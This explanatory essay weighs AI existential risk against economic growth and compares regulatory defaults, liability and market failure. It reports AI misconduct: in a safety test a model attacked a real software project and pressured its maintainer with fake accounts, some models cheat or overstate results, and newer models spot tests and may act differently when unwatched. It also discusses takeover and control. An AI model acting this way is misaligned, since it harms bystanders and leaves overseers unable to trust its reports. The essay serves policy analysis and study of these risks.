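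The best reply is that AI may become dangerous before the rest of the economy has adopted it. An AI company can start using a new model the day it finishes training it. If that model speeds up the research behind its successor, capabilities could advance quickly while hospitals are still running pilot projects. Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, made a similar argument in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They added that people were already adopting AI quickly, including in risky settings. The attack on Hugging Face supports them on one point. The company's own caution about deployment would not have protected it, because it had never given OpenAI's agents any authority.

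The two groups published a joint statement in late 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would no longer be a normal technology if companies soon built and deployed systems able to do nearly everything people can. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion inside a company would be bad and governments should watch for one. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether systems that capable are coming soon.

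### How likely is a catastrophe?

The newest large set of forecasts is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. They gave separate answers for a world in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

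| Median expert's probability of such a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert put the risk from all causes this century at 15% if AI progresses rapidly, so AI would account for most of it. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

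Experts give much higher probabilities when the question covers less severe outcomes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts from late 2025. If companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts thought 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. With practical safeguards in place, that number fell to five. But "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or just $100 billion in losses, which is about a third of 1% of America's annual GDP. The 24 risks also included inequality and unemployment, which could easily cost that much without threatening anyone's survival, so a politician who quotes this survey as evidence about extinction is misusing it.

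Some of the people closest to the technology are far more worried than the panel. Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, organized by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover, Christiano meant that AI systems would be in charge and people would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person would be to stop the American military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he also told the audience an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room.

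A few days later, Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, said in an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He also said that without a slowdown there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within that year.

Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert on the forecasting panel gave a 1% chance of mass death by 2030, while Christiano gave a 50% chance of an AI takeover over roughly the same period. The estimates aren't directly comparable because a takeover could leave most people alive, although Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many would die. But if only one takeover in five killed a tenth of humanity, his estimate would still imply a 10% chance of mass death, ten times the panel's figure. The panel also answered before the attack on Hugging Face and the faster progress that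 alarmed Amodei, which may explain some of the gap. Much of it, though, is probably a real disagreement about how hard such systems would be to control.

Estimates from other researchers at AI companies vary almost as widely. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from the autumn. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on making AI share human goals, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. These are individual judgements, and journalists are more likely to report alarming ones.

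Before 2026, people in this debate often quoted a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which is now mainly of historical interest. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that one question asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered that version, the median was 5%, and a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. When organizers put a similar question to the audience of a public event at Harvard, the median was about 50%. People who attend a talk on extinction are probably more worried than most, so the comparison mainly shows that the estimate depends heavily on who answers.

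Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the objection about present harms, which does not show that the researchers' estimates were too high. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's lead researcher replies that the survey looks less reliable than it is because people have misunderstood its method.

Policy experts outside the industry have started to take the question of existential risk more seriously. In 2025 an article from Brookings, a Washington think tank, said it was good, for now, that governments had lost interest in existential risk. It advised them to focus mostly on more urgent problems while making sure they understood the larger threat. In September 2026 scholars from across Brookings addressed the question in *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?*. In another Brookings piece, *Can we slow down AI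 without losing to China?* (2026), Elham Tabassi and Kyle Chan discussed with Thomas Wright how real the danger of runaway AI is and whether fear of it was overshadowing more immediate threats.

Both sides also cite how current models behave. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheats, according to Buntz's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (2026). People worried about losing control think the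 early stages would look like this. Growth-first advocates can reply that the British test caused no harm and that newer Claude models attacked less. However, the newer models also remarked more often that they were being tested, so they may behave worse when they think nobody is checking.

### How much growth?

The lowest prominent estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI would raise productivity by about 0.66% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would take over by the average saving on each. About 20% of tasks were exposed to AI, and he expected companies to find it profitable to automate 23% of those within the decade, or 4.6% of all tasks. He put the average saving at 14.4%.

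Even if automating every exposed task were profitable, the same formula would give less than 3% over the decade. The number would be much larger only if AI did many more kinds of work than Acemoglu assumed, or sped up the discovery of new ideas. His exposure figures describe AI at about the level of GPT-4, which is now far behind the best models. His estimate is therefore a poor guide to the systems the two sides are arguing about, although his point that capable technology can be slow to become profitable still holds.

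In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people to forecast AI capabilities and economic effects separately. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast in every group was that American GDP would grow by 2.5% a year, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

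The economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, including 14% for rapid progress, in which AI could outperform all software engineers and run a business as well as a competent chief executive. Even with rapid progress, their median forecast for economic growth in 2050 was only 3.5%. AI experts forecast 5.3%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. One participant, who writes as Bayesian Investor, predicted growth of 32% a year between 2030 and 2050 without assuming any particular scenario.

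The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarizes economists' reasons for doubting explosive growth, which include slow adoption, shortages of chips and energy, an aging population and trade wars. Some also mentioned that AI might cause a social collapse. Advocates of explosive growth answer that if AI can do research and robots can build factories, the economy can produce more workers and inventors, which no earlier technology allowed. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long run mainly because they expected very capable AI to affect the economy differently, and less because they expected it at different times, so better models alone will not settle the argument.

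If the economists are right, AI's economic benefits justify less extinction risk. In Jones's first model, the highest annual risk worth taking is about 1.7% if growth is 10%, but under 0.6% if growth is 3.5%. Better health may be a stronger reason than growth to develop AI quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, experts predicted 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with 1.65 million if it is slow.

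The measured effects of AI have been modest so far. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to the Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, from August, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. Karger and colleagues review mixed evidence on jobs. One study found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar fall but could not link it to employers' adoption of AI.

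Growth-first advocates attribute these figures to the usual delay before a new technology pays off, and worry that regulation would lengthen it. Narayanan and Kapoor's side treats the delay as the main evidence that AI is a normal technology. People who fear an AI takeover can accept all of these figures, since their argument depends on what happens inside a few companies. The flat profit figure is still a problem for anyone who expected AI to have transformed the economy by now.

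### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Beliefs about how fast AI is progressing also shape what people want from government. FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) notes that people who expect superintelligence soon might see cyberattacks beyond human control as a reason for a "revolutionary" approach to regulation. The most direct evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

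METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast relies mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central figure of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

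METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

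*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), published in October by the research group Epoch AI, gave a less dramatic picture. Epoch AI challenged models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of inventiveness.

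The two findings are compatible because METR measured how fast a company improves when people and AI work together, while Epoch AI measured whether AI could come up with an important idea by itself. AI can already do a lot of research work without having such ideas. For example, The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller OpenAI model from fairly vague instructions.

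How far this kind of help can speed up research depends on what AI cannot yet do. If a fraction s of researchers' time goes on work that AI cannot accelerate, and AI makes everything else k times faster, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

If s is one half, even instant coding could only double the pace. Kwa, a researcher at METR, used a related argument to explain why a large increase in code need not bring an equally large increase in progress. This was a personal view, and some colleagues reject it. Growth-first advocates can therefore see the doubling as a useful productivity gain that will level off while people still have to supply the ideas. The other side thinks the current value of s is temporary. AI companies are working hard to reduce it, and if it approaches zero, the limit on acceleration disappears.

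### What should change a reasonable person's mind

Someone who thinks AI is a normal technology should reconsider if US growth stays well above 3.5% for several years and productivity rises across many industries, which would be hard to explain as ordinary adoption. US growth last averaged more than 3.5% over a decade from 1992 to 2001. People who expect a boom should lower their expectations if AI use keeps spreading for another five years while growth stays near 2% and most companies still see no effect on profits.

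Economic statistics are much less useful for judging the risk of a takeover, because the danger could grow inside AI companies before it visibly affected GDP. Repeating the Epoch AI test would be more informative, as long as the target is always a method too new for the models to have read about. The argument that people will remain the bottleneck would be much weaker if a model matched the human researchers without help, or if METR found that the pace was several times the old rate, especially on messy work without clear answers. Growth-first advocates should also worry if models keep attacking outsiders after their developers have specifically trained them not to.

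Evidence could also reassure the other side. The pace of progress might level off even as AI takes over more of the research, or each generation of models might misbehave less than the last, including in tests that the models cannot recognize as tests. The most reassuring evidence would be a control method that researchers develop on weaker models and that keeps working, without adjustment, on much stronger ones.

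Waiting to see whether Christiano is right would teach us little. Suppose someone gives equal weight to his estimate of a 50% chance of takeover and a sceptic's estimate of 1%. If three years of full-speed development pass without a takeover, that person should still give Christiano's view a probability of about one in three, because his estimate also implies a 50% chance of no takeover.

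## Who has to prove what before AI is released

Companies will release many more AI models before anyone knows whether the pessimists are right, so the law needs a default rule for when the evidence is inconclusive. Under the precautionary principle, developers have to show that a new model is safe before they release it. Under permissionless innovation, they may release it unless somebody else shows that it is harmful. If nobody can prove either, the side with the burden of proof loses, so the model is withheld under the first rule and released under the second.

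### Precaution and its victims

The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, traces it to West Germany in the mid-1970s and to the United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weak version, under which governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Scientists, lawyers and environmental activists issued a stronger version in the Wingspread Declaration of 1998, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

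Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, accepts the weak version as a truism, since people sensibly buy smoke alarms without expecting a fire. He objects that the strong version forbids every option, including precaution. Long drug trials protect patients from bad drugs, but other patients die waiting for good ones. Banning nuclear power prevents reactor accidents but may lead a country to burn more coal. A government that must avoid every serious risk has no basis for choosing between these options. Sunstein thinks the rule seems useful only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. For example, they feel losses more keenly than missed gains and fear new risks more than familiar ones.

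His objection shows that "better safe than sorry" doesn't settle the argument about AI, because people have to compare the dangers of restricting it with the dangers of leaving it unrestricted. It doesn't show that restricting AI would be a mistake. The comparison is especially hard when nobody can put a probability on the worst outcome. In *'We simply do not know'*, Sunstein considers handling such cases with the "maximin" rule, which is to choose the option whose worst case is least bad. He rejects it as a general rule, because a society that spent money to remove every conceivable catastrophe might have nothing left for more likely problems. Eliminating the worst case for AI would also mean losing enormous gains in health and wealth. Still, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable if a catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown, and it would be imprudent to wait and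 learn.

### Permission by default

The fullest defense of the opposite default is Adam Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2016), which he wrote at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center in Virginia. He argues that the internet flourished because inventors did not need officials' approval, and that governments should extend the same freedom to other technologies. He writes that policy based on worst-case scenarios prevents the best outcomes. In his view, people who want to restrict an invention should have to make a compelling case that it will do serious harm.

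Thierer applied this to AI in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022). He argues that engineers learn how a product fails by watching people use it, so rules written in advance will restrict harmless products and miss the problems that matter. He prefers to deal with harm afterwards, through lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law.

But Thierer's default has exceptions. His book says precaution might make sense when harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic. It cites uranium and bazookas as things governments rightly restrict. The 2022 essay adds autonomous weapons. In an interview with Jared Meyer, Thierer also mentioned new drugs with dangerous side effects.

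Human extinction would be tangible, irreversible and catastrophic, but most experts do not consider it highly probable, and it may not be immediate. Thierer does not say how many of the conditions a danger must meet. Requiring all of them would be too strict, since the rule would allow a technology with a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. It would probably also allow private stocks of uranium, because most owners would never hurt anybody. His own examples therefore leave room for treating frontier models differently from ordinary software, and the argument is then about whether those models are more like the internet or more like uranium.

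People concerned about present harms have a different complaint. Thierer generally doesn't count "intangible" harms as grounds for precaution, though he conceded in *does permissionless innovation even mean anything* (Technology Liberation Front, 2017) that neither camp has a widely shared definition of technological harm. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski also criticizes regulation that assesses risks in advance. As *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) summarizes her argument, such regulation assumes that society will adopt the technology, and it can miss harms that are hard to measure. Shifting the burden of proof would not fix either problem.

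### What a year's wait is worth

A strict default will block some safe systems, and a permissive one will let through some disastrous ones. An invented example shows what the choice between these errors depends on. Suppose an AI system is worth +100 to society if it is safe and −400 if it is harmful, and the chance of harm is 5%. Waiting a year before release would reduce the benefit by 10.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
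|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 400 | 75 |
| Wait, and learn whether the system is harmful | 0.95 × 90 | 85.5 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 0.95 × 90 − 0.05 × 400 | 65.5 |
| Release now, if people can undo the harm (−20 instead of −400) | 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 20 | 94 |

Waiting is better than releasing immediately if society learns during the year whether the system is harmful, because it can then cancel a harmful one. If society learns nothing, it loses some of the benefit and still faces the whole danger. If people can undo the harm, immediate release is best, even if waiting would reveal everything. People who accept the 5% can therefore still disagree about when to release the system, because they disagree about whether harm is reversible and whether delay produces knowledge.

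Real safety tests catch some harmful systems and miss others. In this example, a test that never rejects a safe system would have to catch at least 47.5% of harmful ones to justify the year's delay. That rate may be hard to reach, because a dangerous model that detects the test might behave well until its release. Advocates of delay therefore need to explain what researchers would learn in the extra time. Higher stakes make waiting easier to justify, however. With a loss of 400, a delay that reveals for certain whether a system is harmful is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is above 2.4%. With a loss of 40,000, that threshold falls to about 0.025%.

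Growth-first advocates use the same reasoning about laws. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) asked a congressional working group to hold off on regulating AI while the country learns more. He worries that rules are hard to undo, and his 2022 essay cites a Deloitte survey finding that 68% of federal regulations had never been updated. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) also argues that the instinct to legislate is usually stronger than the justification for it. Winter and Bullock also want governments to keep as many options open as possible, but they conclude in *Radical Optionality* that this requires radical efforts now.

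One side fears that releasing a model will be irreversible, and the other fears the same about passing a law. A release is harder to reverse, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Legislators can write an expiry date into a law, although they may later renew it out of habit. A moratorium on regulation is also worthwhile only if people learn something during it, and they could learn nothing if it prevents governments from requiring companies to report accidents.

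### When faster growth calls for slower adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extends the problem from one release to a whole economy. In its model, each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how powerful it has become, and some sectors cannot switch back. The longer society goes without a disaster, the more confident it becomes that there will not be one.

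The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting where it can do the least damage. A sector should switch once

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output from switching today. Q_N and Q_O are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss from a disaster. μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is how quickly a disaster would arrive if it is, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The square brackets contain the loss to a sector that cannot switch back, which is all the future output of the old technology plus the amount by which the new one's damage, δ, exceeds its output. Future amounts are discounted at the rate ρ but grow at the rates g_O and g_N.

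In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, the chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20%. A disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average and would do damage worth one to five times a sector's output. Half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. Twenty years without a disaster would lower the probability to about 8%, and 40 years would lower it to about 3%. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, its adoption across all sectors should be spread over about 40 years. If it grows 1.8 points faster, adoption should take almost 60.

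In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster growth is a reason to adopt a technology more slowly if the damage from a disaster would exceed the technology's output. A technology that improves faster also becomes dangerous faster, and faster growth makes the distant future more valuable, so a few years' delay gives up a smaller share of the total benefit. If the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner, though still gradually. Even with large damages, faster growth can bring forward the first steps. In their formula, the first sectors switch after about 9 years in the faster case and 18 in the slower one, although the last sectors switch later in the faster case.

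The 40 and 60 years are poor guides to how long AI should take. In the model, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so switching brings no gain at first. The model also requires growth to stay below the 4% discount rate, which excludes the explosive growth that many people in this debate expect or fear. Most importantly, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger equally fast however widely it uses the technology. They chose this assumption for simplicity and acknowledge that early use might teach people how to use the technology safely.

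In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) shows that whether economic theory favors faster or slower adoption depends on how people discover the harms. If regulators discover them by watching people use AI, faster adoption is generally better because it exposes problems sooner. The case for speed is stronger if society can reverse the adoption.

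### What nuclear power and drug approval show

Growth-first advocates argue that most technologies became safe through use, and that precaution has led to deaths and lost income. They often cite nuclear power. Coal kills hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power per unit of electricity, mainly through air pollution, even when the nuclear total includes the victims of Chernobyl. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that extra pollution, mostly from coal plants that replaced the lost nuclear power, killed about 1,100 people a year.

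This is good evidence that a precaution can do more harm than the danger it is meant to prevent. Sunstein notes that philosophers once used nuclear power to illustrate the case for avoiding the worst outcome, and that the example now looks badly out of date. But Germany's reactors had been running for decades, so officials could have compared their record with coal's, whereas no such record exists for AI systems more capable than people. Regulation also explains only part of nuclear power's troubles, since high construction costs and weak demand for electricity contributed too.

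The evidence on drugs is more mixed. In the early 1960s an American regulator, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. In 1962 Congress responded to the scandal by requiring companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman reported in 1973 that the number of new drugs each year had since fallen by more than half, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained from the law. But the number of new drugs also fell in Britain, so the American law can explain only part of the fall.

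Later research measured both kinds of error. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that allowed the American regulator to hire more reviewers and decide sooner. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons took away at most 56,000. But companies still had to run clinical trials, and patients gained mainly because finished applications spent less time waiting for a decision. The study is therefore a much stronger argument for well-staffed regulators than for abolishing tests. Deadlines also carry risks. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found, also in 2008, that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later.

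### Nobody learns from an extinction

The main answer to the argument that safety comes through use is that people can learn from a bad drug or a reactor accident because most of them survive it. Nobody would survive an extinction, and after an AI takeover people might know exactly what had gone wrong without being able to correct it. Someone can accept trial and error for almost all software and still reject it for the few systems whose first serious error might be irreversible.

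Growth-first advocates can reply that smaller accidents will probably come first and that people will learn from them what to fix. This argument has some merit, since the attack on Hugging Face helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown. But small accidents only help if people respond in time and if the lessons still apply to much more capable systems.

AI also differs from drugs in when the danger begins. An unapproved drug in a laboratory cannot hurt the public, but Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during the British safety test. If a model can reach the outside world before its release, a check just before release comes too late. Regulators would also have to supervise how companies test their models and use them internally.

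### Licenses compared with lawsuits

In law, precaution usually means that a company must get a license or pass certain tests before it releases a product. Permissionless innovation relies on liability, which makes the company pay for harm afterwards, and on regulators who punish misconduct once it happens. The legal economist Steven Shavell set out the classic comparison in 1984. Liability works well when companies know more about a danger than officials do, because it gives companies a reason to use what they know. Licensing works better when a company could not afford to pay for the harm, or when victims would be unlikely to win a lawsuit.

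AEI, a conservative think tank in Washington, favors rules for specific uses of AI and remedies for harm when it occurs. *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products*, from the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, warns that the cost of complying with licensing rules would discourage new competitors. These are good reasons not to require a license for every chatbot, but frontier models are a harder case. AI companies understand these models much better than any government does, which is a reason to rely on liability, but the worst harms the models might cause are far larger than any company could pay for.

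Suppose a company worth $2 trillion wants to release a model with a 1% chance of killing a million people. At the official American value of $10 million a life, the deaths would cost society $10 trillion, so the expected cost is $100 billion. But the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected cost is only $20 billion. It would therefore refuse to pay $50 billion for a safeguard that removed the danger, even though society would gain twice that amount. The larger the disaster, the smaller the share of the damage that the company has a financial reason to prevent. Legal liability would give executives no added reason to prevent extinction, because nobody would be left to sue, though they would still want to protect their own lives.

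Liability also has drawbacks when it works. Gans cites research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability became possible. Growth-first advocates cannot assume that relying on lawsuits would leave innovation unaffected.

Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxing companies for using the technology before anything goes wrong. The tax would equal the expected damage that the company would not otherwise pay for. If officials could not set a separate tax for each sector, they could use Acemoglu and Lensman's "regulatory sandbox", which would ban the technology from the most dangerous sectors until it had a better record, while allowing it in the others. Either policy requires officials to have some idea in advance of where the technology could do the most damage.

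Compulsory insurance would make companies pay for risk in advance without requiring the government to set the price. Insurers would have a reason to inspect a model before covering it, and could refuse to cover one they thought too dangerous. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed combining insurance with extra damages in smaller cases where a company's conduct could easily have caused a much larger disaster. This would give companies a financial reason to prevent catastrophes they could never pay for. But the proposal only works if smaller accidents come first and reveal the larger danger.

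Insurance has limits as well. Insurers have no past AI catastrophes to base prices on, and a single failure could produce more claims than the whole industry could pay. American nuclear operators must carry insurance and share the cost of a large accident, but federal law caps their total liability at roughly $16 billion, and the government also licenses every reactor.

Another remedy is to require companies to publish their test results and report accidents. This would help victims prove negligence and make a delay more likely to produce knowledge. It also fits Sunstein's suggestion that governments should match their response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence public disclosure, and still stronger evidence restrictions. Disclosure costs much less than a ban, so it is easier to justify while the danger is uncertain. But a company can disclose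 a danger and continue anyway. Anthropic, for example, warned investors about existential risk in its prospectus and is still building more powerful models.

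## What each side assumes about governments and markets

If a company keeps building a product that it warns may be catastrophic, whether the law should stop it depends partly on who would enforce the law. Existential-risk advocates mostly argue that markets cannot contain this kind of danger, while growth-first advocates mostly answer that governments would handle it worse. Both arguments are much older than AI, and both do more to discredit the other side's preferred institution than to show that their own could manage the danger.

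### Why competition may not keep AI safe

When someone subscribes to a chatbot, the buyer and seller both expect to gain, but the price doesn't cover any risk to strangers in other countries. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a deal an externality. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, grew up on libertarian writers and still considers himself a "liberaltarian", but he thinks an externality this large calls for law. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) argues that a product that endangers only informed customers should be left to them and the company, but that cities and countries should decide whether to allow one that can kill bystanders. If a product can kill people on the other side of the planet, as he expects superintelligence to do, he argues that governments need a treaty.

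Safety research has a related problem. Once somebody publishes a way to control AI, every company can use it, which makes it what economists call a public good. Suppose that a method would cost $1 billion to develop and be worth $300 million to each of ten companies. Together they would gain $3 billion, but none would pay for it alone.

Competition can also punish a careful company. Imagine two companies that share a market worth $100 billion. If both test their models thoroughly, or neither does, they get half each. If only one skips the tests, it releases first and takes $80 billion. Each company that skips them adds five percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy both. Company A's expected profits, in billions of dollars, are then:

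| | B tests | B skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 50 | 19 |
| **A skips the tests** | 76 | 45 |

A does better by skipping the tests whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore skip them, even though the example counts their own ruin as a loss. Each ends up with an expected $45 billion instead of $50 billion, and there is a 10% chance of catastrophe. Running the tests would be the better choice only if each company's skipping them added more than 37.5 percentage points to the risk. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a fuller model of such a race. They found that it becomes more dangerous with more competitors, and also when the competitors know more about each other's progress. The second result counts against the hope that disclosure laws will calm the race.

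Yudkowsky thinks no single person can change the AI race by leaving it. He writes that if Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, Google would replace him, and that if Google gave up too, its researchers would go elsewhere.

Growth-first advocates can reply that customers pay for safety. Training from human feedback began as safety research and turned out to make chatbots worth buying. Chris McGuire, a technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that leading American labs have held back their most advanced models for fear of misuse, but he writes in *The Coming AI Backlash* that this restraint is "purely voluntary". Companies also have much less reason to fix a fault that would appear only when a model became strong enough to escape control than to fix the faults that customers notice.

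A better reply is that innovation also has positive externalities. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value their inventions created, and most of the rest went to consumers. If so, markets already produce too little innovation, and restrictions would make the shortage worse. This is a sound argument for subsidizing useful AI but a weaker one for leaving dangerous AI unrestricted, because a government can subsidize one and restrict the other unless the same model is both useful and dangerous. In that case, society still has to weigh faster growth against a chance of extinction.

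### Why governments may do no better

When a market fails, a perfect government could improve matters, but a real one might not. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz complained that his colleagues compared real markets with ideal governments. Growth-first advocates often make the same complaint about AI policy.

They point first to what officials don't know. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, so no central authority can gather it. An episode from June 2026 fits his argument well. Internet governance scholar Milton Mueller recounts it in an August essay for the Internet Governance Project (2026). On 2 June Trump signed an order asking companies to give federal agencies access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order stated that it created no mandatory licensing.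 Ten days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the ban on 30 June, after Americans had also lost access for more than two weeks.

Clumsy officials can still be knowledgeable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, caught Claude Mythos 5 attacking a real software project. Companies do not fully understand the risks of their models either. A state can hire people who know how to test models, although it has to compete with the salaries that AI companies pay.

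Another worry is that rules favor dominant firms. A $10 million compliance bill is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but half of revenue for one that takes in $20 million. Europe's 2018 data protection law is an example. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites soon used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers and that the market for those services became 17% more concentrated. Google gained market share relative to its smaller rivals.

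Legislators can avoid much of this by exempting small companies. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and a start-up with that much to spend can also pay for lawyers.

A third argument comes from the economic historian Robert Higgs, who found in 1987 that American governments grow during wars and depressions and never fully shrink back. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and every president since has renewed it. A government that took control of AI during a scare might keep that control long after the scare had passed.

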